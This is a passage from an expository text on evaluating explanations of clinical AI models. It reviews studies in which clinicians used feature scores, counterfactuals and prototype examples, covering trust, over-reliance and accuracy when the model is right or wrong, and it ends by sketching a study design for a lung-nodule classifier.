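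A clinician can correctly guess a model's prediction without understanding the model. If the model is right about a patient, anyone who makes the right diagnosis will also guess the prediction. The test patients should therefore include some whom the model gets wrong. A comparison group is also important. The Alzheimer's survey also asked experts to guess predictions, but it had no comparison group.

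The last two rows belong together because an explanation can help in one situation and harm in the other. If the model is right for a share $p$ of patients, the doctors' overall accuracy is

$$p\,a_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are their accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation raises the first from 85% to 90% and lowers the second from 50% to 40%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 81.5% to 85%. With one that is right half the time, it falls from 67.5% to 65%. A study that reports only overall accuracy therefore gives a result for one particular error rate, which may not be the hospital's.

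Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting its correct advice. To measure either properly, researchers need each doctor's answer before the doctor sees the advice. Otherwise they can't distinguish a doctor misled by the advice from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

### Ratings from 39 nurses and physicians

Brown and colleagues used their risk model for ward patients to measure reported trust and understanding. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from two American university health systems completed the survey. Another 23 started it but didn't finish, so the results may overrepresent people interested in the subject.

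The participants saw five synthetic patients. To create them, the researchers took real patients with a high predicted risk and altered some of their values to raise it further. A physician on the team checked that the results were realistic and looked high-risk. For each patient, participants learned that the model had predicted a high risk, looked at a table of data, and ranked the five features they thought mattered most. They then saw three explanations in random order:

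- **Feature scores** showed how much each value raised or lowered the predicted risk. They came from integrated gradients, the method that compares a patient with a baseline.
- **Counterfactuals** came from CoMTE and showed which series of measurements to replace with another patient's, as in Daniel's example.
- **Rules** listed conditions, such as a heart rate above 92, that would almost guarantee a high-risk prediction whatever the other values were.

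After each explanation, participants could change their ranking. They also rated their agreement with statements about it, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| Average response | Feature scores | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
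| Changes to the ranking of features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Feature scores came first on every measure, but not by much. An average of 0.54 is about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". After adjusting for differences between participants and cases, Brown and colleagues estimated that feature scores led counterfactuals by 0.17 and rules by 0.21 on trust. When they asked about each type in general at the end of the survey, the averages were 0.74 for feature scores, 0.46 for counterfactuals and 0.41 for rules, and the differences were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.059). All of these numbers show how much participants agreed that their trust had risen. The researchers didn't measure trust before and after each explanation.

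The comparison also favoured feature scores in two ways. Their display included every feature that appeared in the other two explanations for the same patient, and the ranking task was about which features matter most, which feature scores show directly. A different task, such as deciding whether to call the intensive care team, might have put the explanations in a different order.

Brown and colleagues' study is weak evidence about example-based explanations in general. It didn't test similar cases or prototypes. Only the counterfactuals showed values from training cases, since the feature scores used training data only to calculate a baseline. Participants saw those values as a few lines on a chart, without the age, diagnosis or outcome of the patient they came from.

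The study also didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions. Participants already knew that the model had predicted a high risk, and all five patients looked high-risk to an expert. More trust was reasonable for these patients, but the study can't show whether the same explanations would have raised trust in a false alarm.

The preferences are more useful for designing a display. Of the 39 participants, 18 (46%) wanted to see several types of explanation together. Of those 18, 15 included counterfactuals and 15 included feature scores. Thirty of the 39 preferred a short list of the top features to a complete one. Physicians considered explanations more important after the survey than before it, while nurses' opinions didn't change. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is less likely to affect.

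### A good example or a good match

When clinicians rate a prototype, they may mix up how well it represents the disease with how closely it resembles the patient's scan. A scan of a tumour with long spikes may be an excellent example of a malignant nodule but look nothing like Maria's, while a blurred scan of an unusual tumour may closely resemble hers despite being a poor example of the disease.

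Song and colleagues asked about the two separately when they evaluated ProtoSSL, their method for learning prototypes from electrocardiograms (ECGs). ProtoPNet learns prototypes and diagnoses together, but ProtoSSL starts with ECGs that have no diagnoses attached. It learns 1,000 recurring patterns, partly by training the network to give two ECGs from one patient similar matches. It then scores how well each pattern separates patients with a given diagnosis from those without it:

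$$\frac{\bar a_{+}-\bar a_{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{+}^2+s_{-}^2\right)}}$$

Here $\bar a_{+}$ and $\bar a_{-}$ are the pattern's average similarity to ECGs with and without the diagnosis, and $s_{+}^2$ and $s_{-}^2$ are the corresponding variances. A pattern with averages of 0.6 and 0.4 and a variance of 0.01 in each group scores 2. The method assigns 14 patterns to each diagnosis so that the total score is as high as possible. It then projects the patterns onto real ECGs, as ProtoPNet does with images.

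Seven final-year medical students compared ProtoSSL with a model that learned its prototypes directly from the diagnoses. They judged 20 ECGs without knowing which model supplied each prototype.

| Share of positive ratings | ProtoSSL | Learned from diagnoses | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25.0 (14.3 to 35.7) |
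| The prototype is a convincing match for the patient's ECG | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15.0 (5.0 to 25.0) |

Both p-values are 0.0156, the smallest value the test can give with seven people ($2/2^7$), so all seven students must have rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. However, the group was small, the students were still in training, and the ECGs covered only four diagnoses.

The version of ProtoSSL that the students rated was slightly less accurate than the competing model, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.900 on the same dataset. Further training on the diagnoses raised ProtoSSL's AUROC to 0.911, but the students didn't rate that version's prototypes, which the extra training might have made less typical. It is therefore still unclear whether one model can have both the best accuracy and the best prototypes.

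Both models had classified all 20 ECGs correctly. This makes the comparison of prototypes fair, but it excludes the most dangerous kind of match, a convincing one that supports a wrong diagnosis.

### Reading EEGs with and without help

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*. Their model classifies EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity that intensive care units use to look for seizures and similar harmful patterns. It assigns each recording to one of six categories by comparing it with prototype recordings from real patients. Some prototypes represent a state between two categories, because many recordings are ambiguous. Pairs of experts who labelled the same recording agreed only 52% of the time on average.

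Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG specialists, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. They had the model's help only once, and the order was randomized so that practice was less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the model. When they had help, they saw a bar chart of the model's probabilities and a prototype recording similar to the one they were classifying.

Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight people improved. The share of seizures they recognised rose from 45% to 65%. They also agreed with each other 62% of the time, up from 47%.

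A gain of 24 percentage points is large, but it's unclear how much of it came from the prototypes, because no participant saw the bar chart alone. Someone who just chose the answer with the tallest bar would probably have improved too. The main results also combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. The researchers had chosen recordings on which experts largely agreed, and these were probably easier for the model as well, so participants may have had few chances to be misled by a wrong prediction.

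### Separating the prediction from the explanation

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor to estimate foetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians first worked alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation. The model was a version of ProtoPNet, and the explanation showed four prototypes with heatmaps. The researchers had simplified the model so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, compared with 42% before.

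| | Image only | Prediction added | Prototypes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's predicted range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Most of the improvement came from the prediction. The further gain with prototypes was not statistically significant (p = 0.6), although the clinicians' confidence rose significantly. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so these clinicians would have done better by copying its predictions. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of either improvement.

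The averages hide large differences between people. With the prototypes, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them generally did improve, but the clinician whose error increased most also described the explanations as interesting.

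The effect may have been weak because the explanations didn't fit the way sonographers work. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, and none of the participants had used heatmaps to read images before. One participant complained that the boxes were often unrelated to the test image. Another stopped looking at the model's predictions after seeing the explanations.

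#### Measuring reliance on a numerical answer

Nicolson and colleagues also define reliance for tasks where the answer is a number, so that advice is rarely exactly right or wrong. A clinician relied on the model if the second answer was closer to the model's than the first had been. This was appropriate if the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's first answer, and over-reliance if it wasn't. A separate measure, the weight of advice, records how far the clinician moved:

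$$\frac{\text{first answer}-\text{second answer}}{\text{first answer}-\text{model's answer}}$$

Suppose a sonographer estimates a gestational age of 150 days, sees that the model predicts 170, and changes her estimate to 160. She moved halfway toward the model's prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.5. This change was appropriate reliance if the true age is 165 days, but over-reliance if it is 152, because her first estimate was closer.

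By this definition, the clinicians used the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without prototypes and 69.2% with them, which wasn't a significant difference. The definition treats changing an estimate by one day the same as copying the model completely, so researchers should also report the weight of advice.

### What happens when the model is wrong

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested Proto-Caps, the lung nodule model with separate prototypes for each attribute. Six radiologists rated the malignancy of 36 nodules. For a third of the nodules they saw only the model's prediction, for another third they also saw its scores for attributes such as spikiness, and for the rest they saw the prediction, the scores and the prototypes. The model was wrong on half of the nodules, far more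 than in normal use, which let the researchers examine both correct and incorrect predictions.

The radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation when the model was right, and least accurate with it when the model was wrong. In the cases where the model was wrong, showing the scores alone made little difference compared with no explanation. The radiologists' confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise with the amount of explanation. The prototypes seem to have made them more likely to agree with the model, whether or not it was right.

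Gallée and colleagues report the accuracies only as plots, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Each display had six nodules with a wrong prediction, and the paper doesn't mention showing a nodule in different displays to different radiologists. One unusually hard nodule could therefore shift a result by up to 17 percentage points. The radiologists also worked from single slices, without the patient's history or the three-dimensional scan they were used to, which may have made them easier to sway.

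Counterfactuals might work differently, because they show what would count against a prediction. Lee and Chew, in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested this with seven therapists and ten laypeople. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth and judged the quality of the movement. They gave an initial answer, saw the model's output with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. One display showed the three most important features. The other added counterfactuals in words, such as the joint angles that would have changed the score. An algorithm generated these values rather than taking them from another patient.

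When the model was wrong, therapists' F1 scores fell from their initial answers by 8.6 points if they saw only feature scores and by 2.8 points if they also saw counterfactuals. For laypeople, the drops were 18.0 and 14.0 points. Lee and Chew describe this difference as a 21% reduction in over-reliance, but that percentage is the overall increase in right decisions (29 out of 136).

Counterfactuals also made people reject more of the model's correct answers. Lee and Chew report this change and the increase in rejected wrong answers as shares of all decisions, which makes the benefit for therapists look about twice as large as the harm. But the model was wrong in five of every eight cases, so there were more wrong answers to reject than correct ones. The next table gives each change as a share of the cases in which it could have happened.

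| Change after adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong outputs rejected | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Extra right outputs rejected | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The therapists became more sceptical of right and wrong outputs by almost the same amount, so there is little sign that counterfactuals helped them tell the two apart. The laypeople did seem to get better at this. If the therapists behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would reject about 3 more wrong outputs and 26 more right ones for every 100 patients. They would probably trust a more accurate model more, so this calculation exaggerates the harm. It still shows why reducing over-reliance isn't enough to recommend an explanation.

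Experiments with the general public don't settle the question either. The review in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* describes mixed support for counterfactuals. In one of its studies, people predicted the outcomes of new cases no better with counterfactuals or examples than with no explanation, and they followed the software's advice even when it was wrong.

Another approach is to give the doctor evidence for more than one diagnosis. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, examine a system that shows similar cases for each possible diagnosis and makes no recommendation. Maria's radiologist would see the closest malignant nodule beside the closest benign one and would have to compare them herself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing reasons against a prediction only when the user's trust is high. It hypothesizes that this will reduce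 over-reliance without an equal increase in under-reliance, which is the right standard given what happened with the therapists.

### Why studies disagree about examples and feature scores

Brown and colleagues recommend feature scores as the main type of explanation, supplemented by others. Other studies favour examples. Gallée and colleagues cite an experiment with tables and text in which examples were better than feature scores at signalling to people that a prediction was unreliable. The largest study in Ud Din and colleagues' review also favoured counterfactual images. The studies differ in what they measured, how they displayed the explanations and what task they used.

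The choice of outcome measure has the best evidence behind it, because Lee and Chew found that trust and decision accuracy favored different displays when the same people did the same task. Participants gave the display with only feature scores an average trust rating of 73.8 out of 100, compared with 45.2 when it included counterfactuals. They also found it more useful and less effort to use. But they made more correct decisions with the counterfactuals, so measuring only trust would have favored the display that led to more mistakes. The model was right in only 37.5% of the cases, so the lower rating was much closer to the trust the model deserved.

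The radiologists' opinions of Proto-Caps also differed from their results. Five of the six said the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy and only three said the prototypes did, yet it was the prototypes that seemed to change their decisions.

Differences in display probably matter too. Lee and Chew presented feature scores as a chart and counterfactuals as sentences, and one therapist preferred the chart because it was faster to read. Therapists took 49 seconds per decision with feature scores alone and 70 seconds with counterfactuals. The quality of the chosen cases could also affect the results. *Cases Are King*, a user study of explanations that present earlier cases, found that a case's similarity to the new situation affected how convincing the explanation was and how much people trusted it. Brown and colleagues chose their donors at random, and closer matches might have received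 higher ratings.

There is much less evidence that the task explains the disagreement. Prototypes added little for the ultrasound images, although it would make sense for examples to suit images, where a highlighted patch has no name, and for feature scores to suit vital signs, since a doctor knows what a high respiratory rate means. The studies of images and of medical records also used different participants and measures, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task. Testing this effect would require one group of clinicians to use both types of explanation on both types of data, with the same outcome measures.

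### A sample study

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether similar cases help radiologists use Maria's nodule classifier. The study could compare four displays:

| Display | What the radiologist sees besides the scan |
|---|---|
| A | The prediction |
| B | The prediction and a heatmap |
| C | The prediction and the three most similar training cases |
| D | The prediction and three random training cases from the predicted class |

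Display D, which shows random malignant nodules, is a kind of placebo. If these change as many radiologists' minds as similar nodules do, then the radiologists are responding to seeing cases from real patients rather than to information about the model.

1. **Choose the nodules.** Use 96 with a confirmed diagnosis, from patients who weren't in the training data. Include 72 that the model classifies correctly and 24 that it gets wrong. A model with more errors than this would give clearer results about over-reliance, but the radiologists might notice and stop trusting it.
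2. **Check the explanations first.** Confirm that the similar cases pass the random-weights test and remove any duplicates. A study with unfaithful explanations would show how persuasive they are, but not whether accurate ones help.
3. **Rotate the displays.** Recruit 24 radiologists and divide them into four groups of six. Each radiologist sees every nodule once, with 18 right and 6 wrong predictions in each display. The displays rotate between groups, so every nodule appears in all four and a difficult one can't count against only one of them.
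4. **Train everyone.** Give the radiologists practice cases with feedback, including some where the model is wrong, so that unfamiliarity with a display doesn't decide the result.
5. **Collect two answers.** For each nodule, record the radiologist's probability of cancer and recommended action before the model's output appears, then again afterwards. Record the time taken too.
6. **Ask for opinions last.** After the final answer, ask whether each similar case was a good example of its diagnosis and whether it matched the patient. Asking earlier could change how the radiologist uses it.
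7. **Test understanding separately.** At the end, show 20 new nodules without predictions, half of them misclassified, and ask the radiologists to guess what the model will say. Since everyone has now seen all the displays, a comparison needs a second group of radiologists who have used only display A.

The main outcomes should be the radiologists' accuracy when the model's prediction is right and their accuracy when it is wrong, and the researchers should commit to both before collecting data. If 24 radiologists each see 6 wrong predictions with each display, every display gets 144 answers to wrong advice. If about 40% of those answers are mistakes, the 95% margin for the difference between two displays is roughly ±11 percentage points. With the 36 answers per display in the Proto-Caps study, the margin would be about ±23 points. Both margins assume that the answers are independent, but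 answers from the same radiologist or about the same nodule are not quite independent, so the final analysis should account for this.

Asking for an answer before showing the prediction may make the study underestimate over-reliance if the hospital's software will show the prediction immediately. Lee and Chew used the same arrangement partly because earlier work suggests that it reduces over-reliance. The hospital could show some radiologists the prediction from the start and compare their final answers with those of the others.

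The researchers can estimate the effect in practice by putting the two accuracies into the formula for overall accuracy and replacing the study's 25% error rate with the model's real one. They should also report each radiologist's results, because several could do worse even if the average improved. Display C would be worth adopting if radiologists did better with it than with A when the model was right, no worse when it was wrong, and better than with D. If C and D both raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, the cases would mainly be persuading radiologists to agree with the model.
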